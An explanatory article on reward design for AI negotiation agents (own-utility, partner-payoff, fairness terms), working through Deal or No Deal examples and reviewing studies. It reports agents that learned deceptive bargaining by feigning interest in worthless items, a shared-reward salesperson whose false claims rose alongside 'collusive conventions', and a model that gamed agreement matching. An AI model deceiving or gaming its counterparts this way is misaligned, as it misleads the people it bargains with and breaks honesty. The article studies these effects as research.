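# Partner-Payoff, Fairness and Agreement Terms in the Rewards of Negotiation Agents

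## Training an agent to negotiate for its own points

A negotiation agent is a computer program that bargains with a person or another program until they agree on terms or give up. Older systems exchanged moves from a fixed menu. Since about 2017, researchers have also built agents that bargain in ordinary written language, and people have begun to give them real tasks such as scheduling meetings, comparing offers and haggling over prices (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*). The person or organisation an agent negotiates for is its principal.

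Developers often train negotiation agents by reinforcement learning. The agent plays through many negotiations, a formula gives each outcome a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes the choices that preceded high rewards more likely. The usual formula is an own-utility reward, which equals the points the agent itself gets from the deal. Some designers add a partner term, meaning any part of the reward that depends on what the other negotiator gets. They may also add reward for closing a deal or for bargaining in a certain manner. Understanding what these additions change requires knowing what the own-utility reward produces by itself.

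### The Deal or No Deal task

Much of the evidence comes from one small game. In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls and exchange messages to divide it. Each player has a private list of what each object is worth. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, but the lists differ. Every type of object is worth something to at least one player, and some objects are worth something to both, so the players cannot both score 10.

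When one player signals that the two have agreed, each separately records the split. If the records match, each player scores the value of the objects it received; otherwise both score zero. After ten turns, a player may also end the conversation without a deal, which gives both zero.

A negotiator's reservation value is what it gets without a deal, and so the least it should accept. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a kilogram of rice that the buyer can get elsewhere for $2.00 and the seller can sell elsewhere for $1.00. Both do better trading at any price in between than not trading. In Deal or No Deal both reservation values are zero, so in theory a player should take a deal worth a single point over no deal. Real people often don't, which matters a lot for the results below.

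### Two books, one hat and three balls

*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) includes a short negotiation between two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice had been trained by reinforcement learning with its own points as the reward, while Bob had only learned to imitate human negotiators. They were negotiating over 2 books, 1 hat and 3 balls. To Alice, each book was worth 1 point, the hat 2 and each ball 2. To Bob, the books were worth nothing, the hat 7 and each ball 1.

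Alice opened by asking for the balls, the hat and a book. Bob offered the balls and one book. Alice then claimed the balls and the hat, and Bob accepted. Alice scored 8 and Bob scored 0, the same as he would have scored with no deal.

There are 24 ways to split this pool. The table gives the ones that matter most.

| Alice gets | Bob gets | Alice's points | Bob's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
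| hat, 3 balls (the actual deal) | 2 books | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 book, 3 balls (Bob's offer) | 1 book, hat | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| 2 books, 3 balls | hat | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| 2 books, 2 balls | hat, 1 ball | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| everything | nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The last column is joint welfare, the sum of both negotiators' payoffs. It peaks at 15, when Bob gets the hat and Alice gets the rest. Alice has 8 points in both this deal and the one the programs made, because two books are worth as much to her as the hat. Bob has 7 points in this deal and none in the one the programs made.

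A deal is Pareto-optimal if no change to it would help one side without hurting the other. The actual 8–0 deal is not Pareto-optimal, since swapping the hat for the two books would have given Bob 7 points without lowering Alice's score. Bob's offer of 7–7 is not either, because the single book it gives Bob is worth nothing to Bob and one point to Alice. Five of the 24 possible splits are Pareto-optimal (10–0, 8–7, 6–8, 4–9 and 2–10). The first leaves Bob with nothing, so a Pareto-optimal deal is not necessarily fair.

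In negotiation theory, value creation means enlarging the total by giving each side what it values most, as in the step from 8–0 to 8–7 in this table. Value claiming means taking a larger share of a fixed total. Haggling over the rice is pure claiming, because any price between the buyer's and seller's limits divides the same $1.00 of gain between them. Deal or No Deal mixes the two, and a demand for the hat looks the same in the transcript whether the hat is worth 7 points to the player or 2.

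An own-utility reward is 8 both for the deal that left Bob with nothing and for the deal that would have given him 7. The only thing in training that pushes an agent toward the second deal is the chance that a partner refuses the first, and Bob accepted it.

### Measuring a deal

Researchers report several numbers because any one of them can be misleading on its own. The most common are the agent's own points, the two sides' combined points, the agreement rate (the share of negotiations that end in a deal rather than a walkaway) and the share of deals that are Pareto-optimal.

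Agreement rate is the easiest measure to raise and the least informative about deal quality. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of simulated negotiators reached agreement 96.2% of the time, but only 0.7% of their deals were Pareto-optimal. Packages picked at random from those acceptable to both sides did no worse, and were Pareto-optimal 1.1% of the time. The average negotiated deal lost 20.5% of the joint value available. By the same measure, the 8–0 deal between Alice and Bob lost 7 of 15 points, or 47%. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models on 160 buying and selling tasks. Even the model that reached the Pareto frontier most often did so 21.2% of the time, and many of its deals were lopsided.

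An agent's own points, averaged over all negotiations, equal its agreement rate multiplied by its average points in the deals it closes, because a walkaway counts as zero. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test suite for negotiation agents, reports all three quantities, so readers can distinguish an agent that closes deals reliably from one that earns many points in the few deals it closes. This distinction is key to interpreting the 2017 experiment.

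### The training recipe and the frozen partner

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 conversations between people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants reached a deal in 80.1% of the conversations and averaged 6.0 points, and 76.9% of their deals were Pareto-optimal. The researchers then trained a neural network in two stages.

In the imitation stage, the network learned to predict each word that people had written, given the pool and one player's values. It also learned to predict the split that each conversation ended in. The trained network wrote fluent messages, but the researchers considered it too willing to compromise.

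For the reinforcement stage, they made two copies of the imitator: an agent that kept learning and a frozen partner, a simulated negotiator that did not change while the agent trained against it. They froze the partner because the messages had drifted away from human language when both copies learned. To further limit this drift, they made one update on the human conversations after every four reinforcement updates.

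The two copies then held 4,086 conversations. After each one, the algorithm credited every word the agent had written according to

R = γ^(T−t) × (r − μ)

where r is the agent's own score, μ is the average score so far, T is the length of the conversation, t is the position of the word in it, and γ is 0.95. Suppose the average so far is 6 and the agent scores 8. The last word of the conversation gets a credit of 2, and a word ten places earlier gets 2 × 0.95^10, about 1.2. Words with positive credit become more probable and words with negative credit less so. Bob's score appears nowhere in the formula. It can affect the agent only through Bob's willingness to sign.

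Lewis and colleagues also gave some agents a form of planning they called rollouts. Before each message, the agent drafts ten candidates, simulates five possible continuations of the conversation for each, and sends the candidate with the highest expected score for itself.

### Results against the simulated partner and against people

The researchers tested each agent against the plain imitator and then against people, who believed they were talking to other people.

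| Agent | Opponent | Own points | Opponent's points | Agreement rate | Pareto-optimal deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | imitator | 5.4 | 5.5 | 87.9% | 49.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | imitator | 7.1 | 4.2 | 89.9% | 58.6% |
| Reinforcement learning and rollouts | imitator | 8.3 | 4.2 | 94.4% | 74.8% |
| Imitation only | people | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | people | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% | 69.1% |
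| Reinforcement learning and rollouts | people | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 82.4% |

Training the agent on its own points raised those points from 5.4 to 7.1 against the imitator, and to 8.3 with rollouts. The agreement rate also rose.

In negotiations with people, the agreement rate fell from 76.5% to 67.3%, and to 57.2% with rollouts. Lewis and colleagues attribute this to harder bargaining. The agents tended to rephrase the same demand repeatedly, and many people took zero points rather than give in. The frozen partner had seldom refused a deal this way, because it had learned from conversations that mostly end in one.

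Lewis and colleagues concluded that agents trained by reinforcement learning outperform imitators in negotiations with humans, but their results support this only for deals that closed. In those deals, the trained agent averaged 6.4 points, or 8.0 with rollouts, compared with 6.2 for the imitator. Over all conversations, the trained agent averaged 4.3 and the imitator 4.7. Adding rollouts to the trained agent let it beat its human opponents, 4.6 to 4.2, but mainly by lowering their score, and it still earned slightly less than the plain imitator. Only the imitator with rollouts earned more than the plain imitator, averaging 5.2.

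In deals that closed, the two players together made 13.8 points with the imitator and 15.1 with the agent that had both training and rollouts, so the harder bargainer found better trades. But when failed negotiations count as zero, the joint score falls from 10.5 with the imitator to 8.8 with the harder bargainer.

Some of the 42.8% of failures in the last row may be recording errors. Lewis and colleagues counted a conversation as a deal only if both sides recorded the same split, so a recording error looks like a walkaway. In a later study on the same task, Chawla and colleagues found mismatched records in nearly 30% of cases, mostly because of mistakes by the model or the person, and corrected them by hand. Such errors are less likely to explain the steady fall in the agreement rate from one agent to the next, which went along with longer conversations (7.2 turns for the agent with training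 and rollouts, 5.3 for the imitator).

### Feigned interest in worthless items

The 2017 paper is best known for transcripts in which the agent asked for items worth nothing to it, then gave them up as a concession. In one, the two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and the four books and one ball were worth nothing. The agent first offered the person the ball in exchange for everything else. When the person refused, it asked for only the hats and "conceded" the rest. The person accepted, and the agent scored 10 points to the person's 6.

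Lewis and colleagues described this as deception that the agents learned by pursuing their goals, without anyone designing it. They explained that an agent trained only to imitate people would rarely deceive, because the people in the data were generally honest, but that a deceptive message may earn a high score. An own-utility reward counts only the agent's points, regardless of how it got them.

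This claim is well known, but the evidence for it is limited. Lewis and colleagues reported numerous cases but printed only one, and they did not measure how often it happened or compare the rate with the imitator's. In the printed exchange, the agent may have just demanded nearly everything and then settled for what it valued. It was deception only if the agent made its opening demand in order to give the partner a false belief, and the transcript alone does not show how the agent arrived at that demand.

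### The same game with language models

Seven years later, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, ran the task with GPT-3.5, OpenAI's general-purpose language model. Two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers trained the model on the conversations that scored above average. They repeated this for up to ten rounds, updating both copies instead of keeping one frozen as a partner. Their main experiments used no human negotiation data.

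With an own-utility reward, the model's average score against people rose from 0.8 to 4.9 and its agreement rate rose from 13.3% to 76.5%. Almost all of the gain in score came from reaching more deals. When Liao and colleagues excluded games without a deal, they found almost no correlation (−0.04) between further rounds of training and the score against people. Only 49% of the games with people ended in a Pareto-optimal outcome.

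They found less dishonesty after training. They had GPT-4, a stronger model, flag messages that misstated a player's values, proposed an impossible split or contradicted what the two players had agreed, and the flagged share fell from 27% to 6%. This result and the 2017 finding hardly measure the same thing, though they look like opposites. The untrained model often made up objects and misremembered its own values, so much of the fall probably came from the model becoming less confused. GPT-4 would probably not have flagged the trick with the four worthless books either, since the agent only asked for things and never stated a false value.

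Hua and colleagues brought the recipe up to date with a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and dropped the imitation stage for this game altogether. Their reward still rises only with the agent's own points, but they rescale it by how much the player could reasonably hope for. For a player whose share of the 10 points is z, it is

r = [σ((z − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)] / [σ((1 − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)]

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The benchmark m is the player's best share among deals that are both Pareto-optimal and envy-free, meaning that neither player would rather have the other's bundle. For Alice that deal is 8–7, so m is 0.8. A score of 7 then earns a reward of 0.50, a score of 8 earns 0.68 and a score of 10 earns 1. Fairness enters the benchmark but not the payment: the 8–0 deal also earns 0.68, so this remains an own-utility reward in substance.

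Training raised the model's average utility on the game from 0.583 to 0.656, close to the 0.663 of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2. After a refusal, the trained model more often held out for valuable items and made a counter-offer. In one game where hats and balls were worth 5 points each and books nothing, the untrained model met resistance by settling for a book. Failures to agree fell to 0.5%, from 4.5% in a version trained by imitation alone, so training on own points does not always produce more walkaways. In price bargaining, however, Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that training on own profit made agents stronger but less honest.

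### Four additions to the reward

Designers who find own points too narrow have tried four kinds of added term.

- A partner-payoff term adds some fraction of the other side's points to the agent's own, so that 8–7 pays more than 8–0.
- A fairness term depends on how evenly the payoffs are divided, and can rank Bob's offer of 7–7 above 8–7 even though the total is smaller.
- An agreement bonus pays a set amount for closing a deal, whatever each side gets from it.
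- A style term starts from a written description of how the agent should negotiate, and pays according to how well a language model judges the conversation to match it.

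## Adding the partner's payoff to the reward

The simplest partner term is a weighted sum:

R = αR_own + βR_partner

The reward is αR_own + βR_partner, where R_own is the agent's points from the deal, R_partner is the other negotiator's points, and the designer picks the weights α and β before training. With α = 1 and β = 0 this is the own-utility reward, and with α = β = 1 it is joint welfare. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues took the formula from a 2017 paper by Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer. They call an agent selfish if β = 0 and prosocial if both weights are 1.

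### What the weight changes

The table gives Alice's reward for five of the deals in the earlier negotiation with Bob over 2 books, 1 hat and 3 balls. Her α stays at 1 while her β increases.

| Alice–Bob points | β = 0 | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 8–0 (the actual deal) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8–7 | 8 | 9.75 | 15 | 29 |
| 7–7 (Bob's offer) | 7 | 8.75 | 14 | 28 |
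| 2–10 | 2 | 4.5 | 12 | 32 |

Under the own-utility reward, 8–0 and 8–7 score the same. Any β above zero makes 8–7 score higher, but with a small β Alice still does best by taking everything.

Each object adds to the sum separately, so the best deal gives Bob an object when β times its value to him exceeds its value to Alice. The hat is worth 2 to Alice and 7 to Bob, so it should go to him once β passes 2/7, or about 0.29. A ball is worth 2 to Alice and 1 to Bob, so the balls should go to him only once β passes 2. The books are worth nothing to Bob and always stay with Alice. Every β between 0.29 and 2 therefore gives the same 8–7 deal, so the designer doesn't need to choose β very precisely in this game.

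### Deals with equal sums

If Bob valued the objects exactly as Alice does, at 1 point for a book and 2 for the hat or a ball, every split would total 10 points. The joint-welfare reward would be the same for 5–5 as for 10–0, so training on it would not push the agent toward either split.

Haggling over the kilogram of rice works the same way, since the two sides' gains add up to $1.00 whether they settle on $1.10 or $1.90.

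*[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) reports three measures of welfare. Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the payoffs, egalitarian welfare is the smallest payoff, and Nash welfare is the product of the payoffs. A 10–0 split scores 10, 0 and 0 respectively, while a 5–5 split scores 10, 5 and 25. Because the sum is the same for both, a designer who wants the even split has to put something else into the reward, such as a penalty for inequality.

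A β between 0 and 1 does not fix the problem either. When the total is always 10, the formula becomes R = 10β + (1 − β)R_own. At β = 0.5 that is 5 + 0.5R_own, so the agent still earns more by taking more, but at half the rate. The larger change is that the agent now loses more by walking away, because a deal that leaves it with nothing gives a reward of 5, while no deal gives 0. When the total is fixed, the partner term therefore works mostly as a bonus for agreeing.

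With β = 1, the partner's payoff can even lead the agent to accept a price worse than its reservation value. A seller that sells the rice for $0.50 loses $0.50 compared with selling it elsewhere, but the buyer gains $1.50, so the joint reward is $1.00, the same as at any other price.

### Putting both sides on one scale

The formula multiplies points, so it depends on the units. Suppose we triple all of Bob's points, so that the hat is worth 21 to him and each ball 3. His preferences between deals stay the same, but a ball is now worth more to him than to Alice. Joint welfare is then highest when he gets the hat and all the balls (2 + 30 = 32, against 8 + 21 = 29 if Alice gets the balls). If we instead divide his original points by ten, the best joint deal gives Alice everything.

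Multiplying the partner's points by some number has the same effect on the reward as multiplying β by it, so the β = 3 column above also shows the case where Bob's points are tripled. The same five deals remain Pareto-optimal, and the ranking by Nash welfare doesn't change, since tripling Bob's points triples every product.

Deal or No Deal makes the scales comparable by fixing the value of the whole pool at 10 for each player. Hua and colleagues put other games on a common scale from 0 to 1. They divide each side's points by the maximum of 36 in CaSiNo, where two campers split food, water and firewood. In price negotiations, they score each side by the share of the bargaining range it captures. They train on only one side's score. If they added the two shares in a price negotiation, the sum would be 1 at every price in the range, so the agent would learn nothing about price from it.

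By convention, this kind of scaling treats each side's best possible outcome as equally good. A family buying its dinner and a merchant with a full warehouse would both score 1 for their best possible price, even if the price matters more to the family.

Cao and colleagues instead use a game in which one unit of each item is worth a random number of points from 0 to 10 to each player, with no fixed total. They add the players' raw points and divide by the highest sum possible in that game. This makes rewards comparable across games, but they still favor giving items to a player that happened to draw high numbers.

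### Binding offers and free symbols

The game is a variant of Deal or No Deal in which two small neural networks divide peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. The networks take turns, and either can end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they run out of turns, or one accepts an impossible proposal, both get zero.

Cao and colleagues at first allowed exactly ten turns. That let one player wait until the end and make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept or get nothing, so they switched to a random limit of 4 to 10 turns. Both networks learned from scratch over 500,000 rounds of 128 games, without imitating human conversations or training against a frozen partner.

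The networks had up to two channels for communication. On the proposal channel, each saw the split the other was offering and could accept it to settle the deal. On what Cao and colleagues call the linguistic channel, each could send up to six symbols from a set of eleven. The symbols had no meaning at the start and did not bind the sender, and the receiver could not verify them. Economists call such messages cheap talk. When only the linguistic channel was open, each network still chose a split on its turn, but the other could not see it before deciding whether to accept.

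The table shows what fraction of the maximum joint reward the pairs reached, averaged over 20 training runs.

| Channels open | Selfish pairs | Prosocial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.81–0.95 (middle half of games) | 0.93 |
| Symbols only | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Both | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Neither | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Pairs of selfish agents bargained well with binding proposals. They got roughly equal shares, each worth more than half of the pool's total value to the agent receiving it, and they lowered their demands as the game went on. In one game the pool was 5 peppers, 5 cherries and 1 strawberry. Player A valued them at 8, 7 and 1 each, and player B at 8, 3 and 2. A's opening demand included four strawberries, though there was only one. By the fourth turn B was asking for 4 peppers and 1 cherry, a split worth 37 to A and 35 to B, out of a possible joint total of 77.

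When they could exchange only symbols, selfish pairs mostly repeated one symbol, and one of the two networks took all the items. They did no better than pairs that could not communicate. This was largely because of the design, since a selfish network has no reason to leave anything for a partner that cannot see the proposal. People who bargain in words, however, can usually read the terms before they sign.

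Most of the paper's best-known gain, from 0.75 to 0.99, came from the change in reward. Prosocial pairs reached 0.95 without communicating, and messages raised that to 0.99. A simple rule gets close to 0.95 without any messages. A network that keeps every item worth more than 5 to it and leaves the rest to its partner would get the pair about 6.4 points per item, or 93% of the 6.8 from a perfect split. The measure also favours the prosocial pairs, since they were trained to maximise joint reward.

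The advantage of symbols over proposals also depended on the random time limit. When the networks always had ten turns, prosocial pairs reached 0.95 with symbols, 0.96 with proposals and 0.85 with neither. Given enough time, they seem to have learned to use proposals as messages.

### Why shared interests make costless messages informative

Cao and colleagues connect their result to a 1982 paper on cheap talk by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. By their account of that paper, we should expect no communication once the two sides' interests diverge by a finite amount. When interests coincide, informative messages can be an equilibrium, meaning neither side gains by changing only its own behaviour.

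For example, suppose Bob tells Alice what each object is worth to him, and she believes him and divides the pool to maximize their total payoff. If he tells the truth, she gets 8 and he gets 7. If he claims that each ball is worth 3 to him when it is worth 1, she gives him the balls as well, so she gets 2 and he gets 10.

With an own-utility reward, Bob gains 3 points from the lie. Alice therefore has no reason to believe him, and if she ignores him, it doesn't matter what he says. With a joint-welfare reward, the same lie cuts Bob's reward from 15 to 12, so Alice can believe him.

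(In Deal or No Deal the fixed total would expose this particular lie, since 7 for the hat and 9 for the balls make 16. The game with peppers and cherries had no fixed total.)

Cao and colleagues suspect that their selfish networks failed partly because they had no memory of earlier games. In repeated play, a partner could punish a misleading message, giving even a selfish agent a reason to send reliable ones. Their networks also had to invent a code from nothing, whereas the selfish agents that Lewis and colleagues trained had already learned English from people, as had later language models. Cao and colleagues' conclusion that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge is therefore about inventing a language, and is little evidence of whether selfish agents can use one they already have.

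### What the prosocial messages contained

To check whether the symbols meant anything, Cao and colleagues trained a probe, a separate classifier, to predict each network's private values from the item pool and all the messages. For prosocial pairs, it predicted B's values correctly 81% of the time and A's 26%. For selfish pairs, it scored 25% for B and 21% for A, close to the 20% it got with blank input. The messages of prosocial pairs also raised the probe's accuracy in predicting the final split from 57% to 80%.

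In the prosocial pairs, B, which always moved second, reported its values, and A compared them with its own and chose the split. In one game with 4 peppers, 5 cherries and 1 strawberry, the strawberry was worth 9 to A and 10 to B. A's first hidden proposal claimed the cherries and the strawberry. After one message from B, A claimed only the cherries. It gave up 9 of its 44 points because the strawberry was worth one point more to B, and the new split reached the maximum joint total of 73.

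A probe can show that a message contains information, but not that the receiver uses it. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in their survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, call the first positive signalling and the second positive listening. They also warn that a lower score without the channel is weak evidence of communication, because the channel adds capacity to the network, which alone may help it learn. By these standards, the evidence that B signalled is strong, while the evidence that A listened consists of the small gain in score and transcripts like the one with the strawberry.

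### A selfish agent among prosocial ones

In the last experiment, one network played against a community of ten in which either one or five members were prosocial and the rest selfish. All of them kept learning. In some runs the network could see a label identifying each partner. Cao and colleagues then tested it against the prosocial members only.

A selfish network paired with these partners collected 97% to 100% of the points the pool could give it when the agents could send only symbols. When they could send only proposals, it collected 76% to 88% without name tags and 95% to 100% with them, because the tags let it learn which partners would give way.

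The formula explains why prosocial partners give way. If a selfish Alice insists on the whole pool, a prosocial Bob gets a reward of 10 for signing and 0 for refusing, while a Bob rewarded only for his own utility gets 0 either way and so loses nothing by holding out.

A prosocial network reached 90% to 98% of the maximum joint reward with the prosocial members, and name tags made no consistent difference. The reward weights that helped two prosocial agents find the best split left a prosocial agent with almost nothing when its partner did not share them.

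### Paying only for efficient deals

*Prosocial or Selfish?* (Sunder, Vig and colleagues, 2018) uses the partner's payoff as a condition in the reward instead of adding it. Two agents negotiate which of six clauses to put in a contract. Each clause is worth a positive or negative number of points to each agent, and each agent's positive values sum to 12 and its negative values to −12. The agents exchange lists of clauses until one repeats the list it just received or they reach the limit of 30 offers.

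The selfish agent's reward is its own points divided by 12. The prosocial agent's reward is

R = R_own/12 if the deal is Pareto-optimal and both sides end up with positive points

R = −0.5 otherwise

Both kinds of agent also get −0.5 if they fail to agree.

Suppose A values clause 2 at 12 points and clause 6 at −1, while B values them at −6 and 12. A contract with only clause 2 gives A 12 points and B −6. A's reward is then the full 1 if A is selfish and −0.5 if A is prosocial. A contract with both clauses gives A 11 points and B 6, and A's reward is 0.92 in either case.

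This condition does not depend on the partner's scale, since tripling B's points changes neither which deals are Pareto-optimal nor which ones leave B with a gain. But it is much stricter than a sum of the two payoffs. For Alice and Bob, the 8–7 deal would meet the condition, while Bob's 7–7 offer would earn Alice −0.5, the same as no deal, because Bob would hold a book that only Alice values. Under joint welfare, 7–7 scores just one point below the best deal.

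Among the deals that pass, the agent is still rewarded only for its own points, so it is prosocial in a weaker sense than the networks of Cao and colleagues. Part of its behaviour is also selfish by design, because the neural network decides only how many clauses to change in the other side's offer, and a fixed rule then changes the ones that raise the agent's own score most.

Sunder and colleagues trained agents in pairs and named each by its own reward and then its training partner's, so SP is a selfish agent that trained against a prosocial one. They tested pairs that had trained together and pairs that had not, over 30,000 negotiations each. A deal counts as optimal if it meets the condition in the prosocial reward. If every pair reached the best optimal deal, the two sides would average 0.70 each.

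| A | B | Trained together | Agreement rate | Optimal deals | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PP | PP | yes | 96.2% | 82.3% | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| SS | SS | yes | 88.3% | 74.9% | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| SP | PS | yes | 91.9% | 86.7% | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| SP | SS | no | 59.0% | 55.8% | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| PP | PS | no | 98.0% | 62.6% | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| PP | SS | no | 90.0% | 69.8% | 0.44 | 0.75 |
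| SP | PP | no | 90.4% | 64.3% | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| SS | PS | no | 93.0% | 69.4% | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Prosocial agents that had trained together had the highest combined score (1.31, against 1.23 for the selfish pair), but in every mixed pairing the selfish agent scored higher than its prosocial partner. Two selfish agents that had not trained together were by far the worst combination, agreeing only 59% of the time.

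Two prosocial agents that had never negotiated with each other before almost always agreed, but only 62.6% of their negotiations ended in an optimal deal. Sunder and colleagues explain that prosocial agents sometimes offer clauses that lower their own payoff, and a prosocial partner may accept them. In one example, two PP agents signed a contract with a clause that reduced each agent's payoff by a point. An SP agent and a PS agent with the same values left that clause out.

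The paper also includes a "meta agent" with a true joint-welfare reward, the sum of both sides' points. At each turn, it picked an offer from one of the four trained agents. Its joint score with every opponent was at least 1.20 points, but it scored less than the selfish opponents did (0.54 to SS's 0.66, for example). It learned a single routine for all opponents, starting with selfish offers and moving on to prosocial ones.

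### The contract agents against people

Sunder and colleagues then had 38 of their coworkers play three games against each agent and rewarded them for every game in which they outscored it.

| Agent | Agreement rate | Optimal deals | Agent's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PP | 87.4% | 70.9% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| PS | 92.9% | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| SS | 73.8% | 60.2% | 0.58 | 0.44 |
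| SP | 72.3% | 59.4% | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Meta agent | 88.3% | 56.4% | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The selfish and prosocial agents' own scores hardly differ. The selfish agents beat people more often in the deals that closed, but they closed fewer deals, much like the hard bargainers of Lewis and colleagues. The reward made a large difference to the agents' human partners, who scored about 0.6 against the prosocial agents and about 0.4 against the selfish ones.

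With only about 100 games per agent, a gap of a few hundredths in the agents' scores means little. Paying people to outscore the agent may also have made them less interested in deals that benefited both sides. Still, the result is evidence that a partner term need not lower the agent's own score when the other side is free to walk away.

### Language models with a cooperative reward

Liao and colleagues use the same weighted sum for GPT-3.5, with α fixed at 1 and β anywhere from −1 to 1. Their own-utility results use β = 0. With β = 1, each player's reward is the sum of both players' points. The table compares these two settings before and after ten rounds of training.

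| | Own points (β = 0) | Both sides' points (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate, with a copy of itself | 6.8% → 96.4% | 6.8% → 91.0% |
| Agreement rate, with people | 13.3% → 76.5% | 32.7% → 64.0% |
| Pareto-optimal, with a copy of itself | 2.2% → 46.0% | 5.8% → 89.6% |
| Pareto-optimal, with people | 8.9% → 49.0% | 16.3% → 38.0% |

When the model played a copy of itself, the cooperative reward nearly doubled the share of Pareto-optimal outcomes. The gain in points was much smaller. The cooperative pair reached 12.1 points together, and two own-utility copies at 5.8 each made 11.6. (The best possible average is 15.)

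With people, the order reversed, and the own-utility model had the higher agreement rate and share of Pareto-optimal outcomes. The cooperative model's average joint score with people rose from 4.6 to a peak of 11.6, then began to fall before the tenth round. The final agreement rate was 64% and the best deals averaged 15 points, so the score could hardly have stayed above 9.6.

Part of the trouble was that cooperative conversations grew longer with training. The models often listed their exact values, as one would expect when neither side gains by hiding them, but people sometimes did not read the long messages in full and then recorded a split that did not match. Liao and colleagues also paid people by the joint score, which gave the people the same goal as the model, so the experiment does not test a cooperative agent against someone bargaining for themselves.

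Honesty improved about as much with the cooperative reward as with own points, so the partner term probably had little to do with the improvement. With the cooperative reward, the share of messages that GPT-4 flagged fell from 24% to 4%.

With β = −1, each player's reward is its own points minus the other's. The 8–7 deal then gives Alice 1 and Bob −1, while no deal gives both 0. In every uneven deal, one player would do better to walk away, and an even deal gives both players 0, the same as no deal. The model still learned to reach agreement with copies of itself, but it did so by submitting the items the other player should get instead of its own. When both copies do this, their submissions still match. In preliminary games with people, the model failed to reach agreement about 95% of the time.

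### Shared rewards in 2025 and 2026

Some negotiation agents are still trained to maximize their own utility. The sellers in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), for example, bargain over contracts with up to ten issues and are rewarded for their own utility, with a fixed penalty if no deal closes. Some recent projects give both sides of a conversation the same reward, though it is not always the sum of their payoffs.

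In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together, one as a car salesperson on the phone and the other as the customer. A call succeeds if the customer agrees to be contacted on the messaging app WeChat. In their main method, each model has its own reward. The salesperson's reward is based mostly on the call's outcome, and the customer's mostly on realistic behaviour. They then tested a version in which both models shared one reward.

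Wang and colleagues evaluated both versions on 500 new simulated customers, with three calls to each. With separate rewards, the salesperson succeeded at least once with 89.6% of customers. With a shared reward, it did so with 38.0%, and the rate of false claims rose from 8.5% to 23.9%. They blame "collusive conventions", patterns that raised the shared score without making the salesperson better at selling.

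The customer's reward measured realism, so the shared reward was not joint welfare, and the drop may differ in size in a real bargain. But the mechanism could affect any two agents that learn together on one reward, because each can raise the score by adapting to the other's habits. In the mixed community that Cao and colleagues studied, different pairs used the same symbols differently, even though they all had one partner in common.

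In the same experiments, when Wang and colleagues kept the two rewards separate but measured both against a common average, success fell to 78.8%. They attribute the drop to the two roles' different reward scales and goals, which distorted the training signal.

*Learning to Negotiate* (2026) has two copies of a language model with opposing personas look for a solution together. Both learn from a single score for the solution they agree on, or get zero if they do not agree. The reward does not include separate payoffs for the two personas, so it cannot show how the benefits are divided between them. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) is closer to the formula used here because it includes training on the sum of both players' rewards in a game called Trust-and-Split.

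## Fairness terms and a test with human negotiators

A reward for joint welfare gives the agent no reason to prefer an even split, so some designers add a fairness term. The term's effect on the agent depends on what the designer counts as fair.

### Four measures of fairness

Researchers mostly use four measures, all of which need only the two final payoffs.

- The equal-split measure is the gap between the payoffs, and a smaller gap is better.
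- The larger minimum is another name for ranking deals by egalitarian welfare, so the best deal is the one that leaves the worse-off side with the most.
- The Nash product is Nash welfare, except that it multiplies only the two sides' gains over what each would get without a deal, as *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) defines it.
- Fehr–Schmidt utility is the agent's own points minus a penalty for every point by which it ends up behind its partner or ahead of it.

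The table applies them to the negotiation over 2 books, 1 hat and 3 balls. The Fehr–Schmidt columns use a penalty of 0.75 per point in both directions. In the 3–3 deal, which is new, Alice gets the hat and a book and Bob gets the balls and a book.

| Alice–Bob points | Gap | Smaller payoff | Nash product | Fehr–Schmidt, Alice | Fehr–Schmidt, Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | −7.5 |
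| 8–0 (the actual deal) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −6 |
| 8–7 | 1 | 7 | 56 | 7.25 | 6.25 |
| 7–7 (Bob's offer) | 0 | 7 | 49 | 7 | 7 |
| 6–8 | 2 | 6 | 48 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 3–3 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 2–10 | 8 | 2 | 20 | −4 | 4 |
| no deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every measure scores the actual deal far below Bob's offer. The measures differ on whether 8–7 is better than 7–7, when the only difference is that Alice gets one more book in the 8–7 deal.

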